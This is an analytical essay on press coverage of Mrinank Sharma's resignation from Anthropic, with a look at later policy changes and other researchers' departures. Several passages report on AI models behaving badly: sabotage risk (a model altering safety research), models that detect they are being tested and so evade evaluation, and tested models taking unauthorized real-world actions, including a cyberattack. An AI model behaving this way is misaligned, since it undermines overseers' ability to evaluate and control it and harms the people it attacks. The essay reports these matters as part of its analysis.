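The departures described as a wave also had little in common. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI that week over its plan for advertising in ChatGPT. She argued that people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and that advertising based on this record could manipulate them. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, two co-founders left within 24 hours without a clear explanation, and Musk said a reorganization had "required parting ways with some people". CNN also mentions a safety executive whom OpenAI had dismissed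 after she opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

Of these cases, Hitzig's is plainly a protest against a company decision, and Sharma's letter seems more specific beside hers. Global News goes furthest, reporting that both researchers expressed grave concern about "the erosion of guiding principles". The word "erosion" comes from Hitzig, who used it about OpenAI. Sharma wrote that living by one's values is hard, which could be true of a company whose principles had not changed.

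Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* covers an even wider group. It mentions an OpenAI employee who had begun to feel an "existential threat" from AI, and a post by the entrepreneur Matt Shumer about AI's effect on jobs, which got 56 million views in 36 hours. Axios adds that most people at these companies still expected to steer the technology without serious damage to society. Sharma doesn't say in the letter whether he shares that expectation.

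### A protest against commercial drift

The Decoder reported that Anthropic was beginning to feel "the OpenAI effect", in which the need to raise billions of dollars forces a company to compromise. Its examples were taking money from authoritarian regimes, working with the US Department of Defense and the data company Palantir, and praising Donald Trump. It presented the letter as suggesting that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles. Business Today (2026) similarly placed the resignation in the context of Anthropic's change from a "safety-first" laboratory into a commercial business seeking a reported valuation of $350 billion.

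Sharma mentions none of this. The compromises may be real, and a company raising such sums surely faces commercial pressure, but the journalists made the link to his resignation. They seem to have drawn it partly from events at OpenAI. The Decoder, The Deep Dive and Landymore all recall safety researchers who left OpenAI and complained that it put products first. Leike wrote directly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sharma wrote no such sentence, so reading Leike's complaint into his letter assumes, rather than shows, that he resigned for the same reason.

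A drift toward commercial priorities at Anthropic is still a reasonable guess at what lay behind the letter, because a company that needs so much money is obviously under financial pressure. Journalists could fairly have offered this theory as background, but it was a mistake to report it as Sharma's view.

### State and military pressure

In *Resignation of Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic and the Future of AI Safety*, an analysis published by the British think tank BISI two weeks after the letter, Kara (2026) argues that the pressure comes from states instead. Kara sees the resignation as a sign that this pressure is growing on the parts of AI companies that deal with safety, as military demand and competition between countries override ethical limits. The main evidence is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models.

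That dispute was real, but Sharma's letter doesn't mention it, or any government, army or conventional weapon. Kara makes the letter fit the theory better by changing some details. Kara calls Sharma's difficulties "recent", although he dates them to his whole time at the company, and calls the pressure "external", although he places it "within the organization". Kara also adds "societal fractures" to the crises he named.

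A demand from outside can cause pressure inside, so the wording doesn't rule out this theory. But a dispute that reached a crisis in early 2026 can't explain pressures that Sharma says he saw over two and a half years. Kara's broader point, that private companies may be unable to keep their own safety rules when governments want something else, doesn't depend on his resignation as evidence.

### A statement too vague to mean much

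Gizmodo and PC Gamer treated the letter largely as a joke. PC Gamer speculated that Sharma's stock might have just vested, and quoted two users of X. One said that a person can end a contract in a single sentence, and the other called the AI safety resignation letter "a distinct literary genre" with enough examples to fill an anthology. Landymore was more suspicious of the genre because such letters often advertise the person leaving or a new company, but conceded that Sharma's plans had little to do with the AI industry.

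These writers had a point that the letter is vague about Anthropic, but the rest of it is less vague than they suggested. Outsiders can match most of the work Sharma lists to public documents, and they can look up the book he cites on the connected crises. Gizmodo and Landymore looked up the book, but they wrote mainly about its odd philosophy and the reputation of one of its authors rather than how it explains Sharma's warning.

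All three also found a message in the sentence about pressures. Landymore saw hints of internal tension over safety. Gizmodo thought Sharma seemed to suggest that Anthropic might not live up to its image as the "good" AI company. PC Gamer saw an "incendiary" implication that the company might be departing from its principles "to compete". But Sharma says nothing about competition, and if the letter is too vague to mean much, it can't support that conclusion.

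### A matter of conscience

South First called the letter a "moral resignation". This description has the most support in the text, since Sharma writes about values and integrity and accuses nobody. According to South First, the letter attracted such different readings because it is emotionally specific but says little about the institution, so readers could project their own beliefs onto it.

Even South First reads some things into the letter. It says the letter describes "values drift", but Sharma doesn't mention a change over time. It also suggests that the pressures might come from product deadlines, competition, office politics and fatigue, which are sensible guesses but aren't in the letter either.

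McGilchrist praised the "courageous stand" of Sharma and Hitzig and urged other AI workers to follow them while it could still make a difference. He believes that AI "spells death, soon", so he saw the resignation as an act of resistance. Sharma was much milder, wishing his colleagues luck without asking any of them to leave.

Rubacek interprets the thread in William Stafford's poem as morality, and acknowledges that Sharma doesn't say this. Rubacek then claims that Sharma spent two years watching people let go of that thread "in rooms the public is never shown". The letter describes no such scene, and the person in the poem never lets go.

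The resignation could also have been a change of career. Agarwal reported that Sharma left to pursue his passion for poetry. That fits his plans, but it leaves out the state of the world and the difficulty of living by one's values, which he also gives as reasons.

### How the wording changed

Outlets varied most in how they reported the letter's sentence about pressures. Sharma wrote that "we" face them "within the organization", but reporters named several different groups as the ones facing them.

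| Account | Who faces the pressures |
|---|---|
| Sharma | People in the organization, himself included |
| Landymore | Employees |
| Semafor | The safety team |
| Tech Brew | Sharma himself |
| The Deep Dive | Organizations developing AI, and society |

Landymore stays closest to the original. Semafor put the verb in square brackets, as "[faces]", to show that it had changed the grammar, but the brackets don't show that it also added "the safety team". That addition suggests that the rest of the company was pressuring the people responsible for safety, a division Sharma didn't describe. Semafor also continued the sentence with "citing concerns about bioterrorism and other risks", as if the pressures concerned bioterrorism. In the letter, AI-assisted bioterrorism appears in the list of work he was glad to have done. Slashdot's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warning 'World is in Peril'*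 then copied Semafor's whole passage word for word.

Tech Brew made the opposite change, reporting that Sharma "constantly felt" the pressures. The heise online article *AI security expert resigns from Anthropic, says the world is in danger* also refers to pressure "he felt". Both wordings turn his observation about an organization into a personal complaint about his job.

The Deep Dive opened its article by reporting Sharma's warning that the company struggles to let its "stated values" govern its actions. It added the word "stated" and cut the end of his sentence, where he extends the point to "broader society too". The American Bazaar wrote that he "insinuated" a difference between what Anthropic seems to say publicly about safety and what it does. Sharma contrasts values with actions, and doesn't discuss the company's public statements. A gap between public claims and private practice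 would suggest dishonesty, whereas a company can fall short of its values while being open about it.

Global News reported that Sharma's "interconnected crises" ranged from bioterrorism to the industry's "sycophancy". In the letter, he mentions sycophancy as one of his research topics, a paragraph before he brings up the crises. The mistake made his warning sound odder than it was, because few people would think flattery by chatbots puts the world in peril.

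Some coverage also exaggerated his role. NDTV's headline, *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits*, gives him a post he never held, though the article itself has the right one. Rubacek called him Anthropic's "safety boss". The Decoder described his team too broadly, as responsible for keeping AI models safe, while Rubacek described it too narrowly, as responsible for stopping Anthropic's AI from helping to make a biological weapon. Anthropic corrected his title in its statement to CNN, but the exaggerated one had already spread.

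Smaller errors suggest that some outlets relied on others' reporting. CNN misquoted "the time has come to move on" as "the time to move on has come", and dated the post to Tuesday when it had appeared on Monday. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) gives the same wrong day in almost the same words, directly above a copy of Sharma's post dated 9 February. Its writer probably relied on CNN. So when several outlets agree about what Sharma meant, they may be relying on one reporter's reading.

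### What happened around the same time

Some readers looked in the news from those two weeks for an explanation the letter didn't give. Anthropic had just released a new model, three other researchers had recently left, and a day after the letter Anthropic published a report on whether the model might commit sabotage. Any of these could be connected to the resignation, but their timing alone doesn't establish a connection.

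AI companies make news so often that any departure will probably fall close to something important. Suppose a company has one notable launch, policy change or safety report a month, evenly spaced. Someone who leaves on a random day has about a 23% chance of leaving in the week after one of these events, and about a 46% chance of leaving within a week before or after one. Anthropic's real pace is probably faster, since the list of changes on its policy page has two entries for April 2026 alone.

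#### The release of Claude Opus 4.6

NDTV and The Deep Dive both mentioned how close Sharma's last day was to the release of Claude Opus 4.6, an upgraded model for coding and office work. On 6 February, Anthropic was already correcting the model's system card, the document that describes its abilities and safety tests, so the release came at least three days before his last day.

Safety researchers might well feel pressure to finish quickly around a launch. But people usually arrange to leave a job in advance, so Sharma may have decided to go weeks earlier, after finishing the study he published in January. He may also have stayed until the launch was over to avoid leaving his team short-handed, in which case the release would explain when he left but not why.

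Landymore linked the departure to Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product whose new plugins had helped set off a fall in share prices because investors feared for software companies. Some Anthropic staff had said in an internal survey that they worried about AI replacing them. Sharma doesn't mention employment in the letter, and other employees' worries are poor evidence that he shared them.

#### The other departures from Anthropic

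PC Gamer listed three other recent departures: R&D engineer Harsh Mehta, AI scientist Behnam Neyshabur and safety researcher Dylan Scandinaro. According to VKTR, Mehta and Neyshabur said they were leaving to "start something new". Scandinaro joined OpenAI as its Head of Preparedness and wrote that AI brought risks of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and that little time was left to deal with them.

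None of these statements criticizes Anthropic. Scandinaro's move to OpenAI is especially hard to explain as an escape from commercial pressure, since The Decoder used OpenAI as its example of a company that had already given in to it. He may have thought he could do more good in a senior post there. People don't always give their real reasons for leaving, so some of the four may have been privately dissatisfied. But four people leaving a fast-growing company within a few weeks, at least two of them for new ventures and one for a rival, could easily be ordinary turnover.

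#### The policy update and sabotage report of 10 February

The day after Sharma left, Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy page and published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The policy's AI R&D-4 threshold concerned a model's ability to do AI research by itself. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" that identified the risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explained how the company would reduce them. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but found this hard to establish, so it published the sabotage report instead of relying on its judgment alone.

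Sabotage here means that a model with access to an organization's systems misuses them, or interferes with decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, it might alter the results of safety research. Anthropic concludes that the overall risk from Opus 4.6 is "very low but not negligible". Anthropic left some passages it considered sensitive out of the public version but let some outside reviewers see them.

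METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report in March and agreed with its overall conclusion but disagreed with parts of its reasoning. In particular, METR thought Anthropic's tests might have missed bad behaviour because the model could sometimes tell it was being tested. The tests had in fact missed some minor misbehaviour, and METR suspected there might be more.

Anthropic had planned the report before Sharma left, so it was not a hurried response to his resignation. In an announcement quoted by NDTV (2026), the company said it had promised such reports when it released an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5. The list of revisions in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that the promise was already in that document before 10 February, when Anthropic added links to the finished report and slightly narrowed the wording to match its original commitment. The report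 is also more than 50 pages long, too long for the testing and writing to have been done overnight. Anthropic could still have chosen the exact day with Sharma's letter in mind, but there is no evidence that it did.

The security blogger at flyingpenguin argues that the report supplied the specifics Sharma had withheld. The blogger quotes the report's finding that Opus 4.6 had an "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse", including for chemical weapons, and adds that a company in Seoul announced the same day that it had broken the model's protections within 30 minutes. Sharma had worked on defences against misuse, so these claims bear on his field, but he doesn't mention Opus 4.6 or any failure of those defences. He may have known what the report would contain, but nothing he has published shows that it influenced his decision to leave.

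## Do later events and resignations show which pressures he meant?

No later event shows which pressures Sharma meant, though several make competition between AI companies a more plausible guess. Two weeks after he left, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if it couldn't make a model safe enough. In the same month, it refused to give up its limits on military use of its models. Other researchers who left OpenAI or Anthropic criticized their employers far more directly than he did, and two people still at Anthropic publicly agreed with part of what one of those researchers wrote.

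### When a later event counts as evidence

A later event supports one reading of the letter over another only if the event would be more likely if the first reading were right, and only if Sharma could have known about the event's causes when he wrote.

Suppose one reader thinks Sharma meant commercial pressure and another thinks he meant the difficulty of disagreeing openly with colleagues. If Anthropic had a 60% chance of raising money that spring whichever reader was right, news that it had done so shouldn't change either reader's view. An event that had a 60% chance of happening if the first reader was right, but a 20% chance if the second was, would triple the odds in favour of the first reader's view.

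The condition about knowledge guards against hindsight. Nolan reported that by September 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing had taken unauthorized actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Sharma could not have been alluding to those incidents in February, though they may be good reasons to worry about AI companies.

### The end of the unilateral pause commitment

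Since September 2023, Anthropic had been publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safeguards required at each level of capability. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed that threshold.

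GovAI notes that the commitment had an exception in a footnote, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Many people nevertheless took the promise to pause as binding, and GovAI faults the company for not correcting them.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, 15 days after Sharma's last day.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
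|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Anthropic would not train or deploy it, subject to the exception | No general commitment to pause |
| Safeguards for much more capable models | Commitments by Anthropic | Mostly recommendations for the whole industry |
| Existing protections against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required |
| Planning and reporting | Assessments tied to the thresholds | Overall risk reports every three to six months, and public but non-binding safety goals |

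Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. In the first, it can't yet make a strong argument that its model is safe, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument for its own, and Anthropic needs time to match them. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival has weak safeguards, which is the case that worries Anthropic most.

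Anthropic's main reason was that risk depends on what all developers do. It argued that if one stopped while the others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The company added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

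Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards that future models would need. Anthropic's tests also left it in a "zone of ambiguity", where it couldn't show whether a model was dangerous or safe. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the biological risk was low. But those results didn't prove that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial hadn't settled the question.

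#### Does the revision explain the letter?

The revision meets the condition about knowledge, because Sharma could easily have known it was coming. The push for it inside Anthropic had begun about a year earlier, and his team had developed the classifiers that the old policy required.

The policy change does less to show which pressures Sharma meant. If he meant that competition was pushing safety aside, a weaker pause commitment is roughly what one would expect to follow. But Anthropic's reasons for the change would have been the same if he had meant rushed deadlines or his own difficulty in speaking up. Anthropic had also revised the policy three times before and did so four more times by July, so a revision soon after someone's departure isn't unusual, although this one was unusually large.

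GovAI mentions another justification for the revision that is closer to the letter's wording. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed a high threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to make such a finding. That incentive would affect people inside the organization and recur with every new model, which fits the word "constantly". It would also fit the title of his confidential document about "ambiguous" worlds.

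This is still a guess, but a better one than most, because the pressure was definite and existed while Sharma was at Anthropic. There is no evidence that his team decided whether a model had crossed a threshold.

The new policy might include something Sharma had worked for. Under the heading "Internal transparency", Anthropic promises to show unredacted final risk reports to staff with regular clearance. Sharma wrote that he was especially proud of his work on "internal transparency mechanisms". Nothing public connects the two, but the possible link is a reason for caution about reading his resignation as a protest against the revision.

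People also disagree about whether the revision put safety aside at all. GovAI's first reaction was rather negative, because dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. GovAI later became more positive, because it had never thought a pause very likely and preferred an honest account of the company's limits to a promise the company wouldn't keep. On either view, competition had shaped an important safety policy at Anthropic by February 2026, though Sharma may have been thinking of something else.

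### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic gave up a commitment in its scaling policy, but it mostly resisted pressure from the US Department of Defense. The department had awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Pushes Back on Pentagon Pressure to Loosen AI Use Restrictions*. They then disagreed over safeguards that would stop the government from using Claude to target weapons autonomously or conduct surveillance inside the United States. A Reuters report in Aaj News' *Pentagon clashes with Anthropic over military AI use* (2026) described the talks as at a standstill on 30 January, ten days before Sharma published his letter.

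The argument dated back to at least early December, when a senior defence official asked Amodei a hypothetical question about using Anthropic's models against a missile attack on the United States. Amodei's answer outraged the official, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Exclusive / Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. The department also chose Google's Gemini for a new military AI platform in December and added xAI's Grok in January, according to the encyclopedia article *Anthropic–United States Department of Defense dispute*. Anthropic therefore risked losing business to its rivals if it refused.

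Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that by mid-February the Pentagon wanted four AI companies to allow their AI to be used for "all lawful purposes" and was considering cutting ties with Anthropic. Anthropic was ready to relax some of its terms, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), but Amodei said it could not accept the Pentagon's request. The administration eventually gave federal agencies six months to stop using Anthropic's products, according to Loyola University Chicago's *The Government’s Block of Anthropic and the Future of AI Procurement*.

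Sharma could have followed the dispute in the news, even if he heard nothing about it at work. It also put pressure on Anthropic to set aside something it cared about. But the contract existed for only the last seven of his roughly 30 months at the company, so the dispute could be at most one example of the pressures he meant.

The Pentagon dispute also fits both Sharma's complaint and his praise. He thanked his colleagues for their readiness to make difficult decisions and stand up for what is good, and a company that risks a large contract over surveillance and autonomous weapons seems to be doing that. A reader could therefore cite the scaling policy as evidence that Anthropic gives in to pressure, or the Pentagon dispute as evidence that it resists. Sharma wrote only that the pressures exist, which would be true whether Anthropic gave in to them or not.

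Anthropic published the new scaling policy on the day of a tense meeting with Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon. But dropping the pause commitment did not give the Pentagon the freedom it was asking for, because the policy deals with catastrophic risks from AI and the limits on military use were in the company's terms of use.

### What other departing researchers wrote

Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, left in May 2024 after disagreeing with its leaders about priorities. When Sharma resigned, The Deep Dive and others recalled Leike's remark about "shiny products". Leike also wrote that his team had struggled to get enough computing power and that OpenAI needed to put safety first. He then joined Anthropic, so he evidently didn't think then that every AI company had the same fault.

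Zoë Hitzig's complaint in February 2026 was narrower and specific enough to argue with. It concerned only OpenAI's plan for advertising in ChatGPT. She compared OpenAI with Facebook and proposed other ways to pay for free access, or independent control over users' data.

Jacob Coxon attacked the whole industry when he left Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. In Nolan's account, he thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first", believing that no rival would be as responsible as they were.

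Coxon expected AI systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He said that the people building them sincerely believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that he had heard senior people express this fear in private. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that he thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he didn't call it fake. It adds that he thought private companies shouldn't make such a decision alone.

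Shaya Zarkesh's statement is the most useful comparison with Sharma's, because he too addressed former colleagues at Anthropic and praised them warmly. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, published on 26 November and updated on 1 December, Zarkesh (2026) says he joined in October 2024, later led a research infrastructure team, and left about three months before writing. He left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

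He explains how good intentions can lead a company to compromise. People who believe that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead. That makes it easier to justify giving up a safety principle to stay ahead. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before the company would risk falling behind.

As an example, Zarkesh says Anthropic's strategy began with doubts about whether to do research to make models more capable at all, then shifted to staying near the front without speeding up the race, and ended with active work towards self-improving AI. He also cites the dropped pause commitment as a safety policy that gave way to competition. He credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, including delaying the training of its next model, but thinks that on balance it has sped up the race and that its distrust of competitors and of China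 has made cooperation harder.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarized the letter, drawing on a Business Insider report. According to its article, *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), Zarkesh wants Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to talk to each other more, and he urges his former colleagues to meet people from other companies.

| Writer | What the employer did | Evidence given | Danger named | Demand |
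|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, on OpenAI | Put products ahead of safety | His disputes with its leaders and his team's shortage of computing power | AI more capable than people | Put safety first |
| Hitzig, on OpenAI | Chose to put advertising in ChatGPT | The company's own plan and Facebook's history | Manipulation of users through what they have confided | Other funding, or independent control of users' data |
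| Coxon, on OpenAI and Anthropic | Joined a race to self-improving AI | What he heard colleagues say, some of it in private | Human extinction, perhaps by the end of the decade | Researchers should call for different conditions |
| Zarkesh, on Anthropic | Sped up the race and weakened safety policies | Public policy changes and his own experience | A faster race with less cooperation | Question the company's beliefs about its rivals and build trust with them |
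| Sharma, on Anthropic | Nothing specific | His own observation and two documents he can't share | AI, bioweapons and other connected crises | None |

Some of the evidence in these statements is easier to check than the rest. Anyone can look up OpenAI's advertising plan or compare two versions of Anthropic's policy. Coxon relied largely on conversations that outsiders can't check, although two of his colleagues soon confirmed part of what he said.

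### The replies to Coxon from inside Anthropic

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied to Coxon that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* also quotes him as writing that Anthropic was doing its best, but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track" to find one.

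Hubinger confirmed that people at Anthropic hold the fear Coxon described. But he didn't say the company was acting irresponsibly, and his remark that it was trying its best suggests he disagreed with Coxon about that. People who read only headlines about insiders backing Coxon can easily miss this distinction.

Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried. In Nolan's account, he said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and the fear that less responsible competitors would otherwise take the lead. He also said that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that "nudge" them towards better behaviour.

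Marks, a serving Anthropic researcher, had publicly named commercial pressure, which Sharma never did. But Marks was answering Coxon seven months later and describing AI developers in general, not explaining Sharma's letter.

### Sharma had room to be more direct

These statements show that someone could criticize Anthropic openly without revealing its secrets. Zarkesh linked to a public analysis of the scaling policy and drew his own conclusion from it. Hubinger and Marks gave their opinions while they still worked there. Anthropic also promises in the revised policy not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. Confidentiality still restricted what Sharma could disclose, but it probably didn't stop him from writing that competition was the problem, if he thought so.

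The comparison is a little unfair to Sharma. He wrote a goodbye to people he was still working with, whereas Zarkesh wrote for the public after three months away and hundreds of conversations with people outside the company. Zarkesh says he didn't see how biased his reasoning had been until he left. Coxon and Zarkesh also wrote after a summer of alarming incidents, when it may have been easier to speak. Sharma's views may also have hardened since February, but later views wouldn't show what he meant in the letter.

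None of the other writers' complaints show which pressures Sharma meant. Leike and Hitzig were writing about a different company. Coxon thought that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and Zarkesh doubted that Anthropic had done more good than harm. Sharma's letter leaves open whether he agreed with both of them or thought that Anthropic was a good company in a hard position.

### How much the other accounts add

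But it is reasonable to argue that Sharma probably saw competitive pressure too, because so many people around him did. Coxon, Marks and Zarkesh described it, as did Joe Benton when he left Anthropic's safety team, and the company gave competition as its main reason for changing its scaling policy. Zarkesh's time at Anthropic overlapped with Sharma's by about 16 months, and Hubinger leads the research area whose retreat Sharma attended in 2024.

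Zarkesh's explanation also fits the tone of the letter unusually well. In that account, kind and conscientious people put a principle aside because they believe the world is safer if they stay ahead, and each of them personally feels the pressure to do so. That would explain how Sharma could admire his colleagues' sincerity, include himself among the people under pressure, and still find it hard to live by his values there.

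The argument is weaker than the number of witnesses suggests, because they aren't independent. Hubinger and Marks were replying to Coxon, and Zarkesh wrote after months of public debate about the race. People who think their company is part of a dangerous race are also more likely to publish a letter than people who are tired of deadlines. Commercial pressure may also have been much stronger in the autumn than anything Sharma experienced. In September, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, compared with the $350 billion reported around the time he left.

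Other insiders' testimony that competition was affecting safety decisions at Anthropic should change a reader's view of what Sharma meant less if the reader already believed this. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 70% chance that Sharma had competition in mind if it was affecting those decisions, and a 10% chance if it wasn't. A reader who was already 90% sure of the effect should start with a 64% chance that he meant competition. If the testimony makes that reader certain of the effect, the chance rises only to 70%. For a reader who began with even odds, it rises from 40% to 70%.

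Neither reader can become more than 70% confident from insider accounts of the race, however many there are, because those accounts can only show what conditions at Anthropic were like. The remaining doubt is about which of those conditions Sharma had in mind. Competition is a sensible first guess, and it may have been one pressure among several. To be more confident, readers would need evidence from Sharma himself, such as one of the two documents or a plainer statement.
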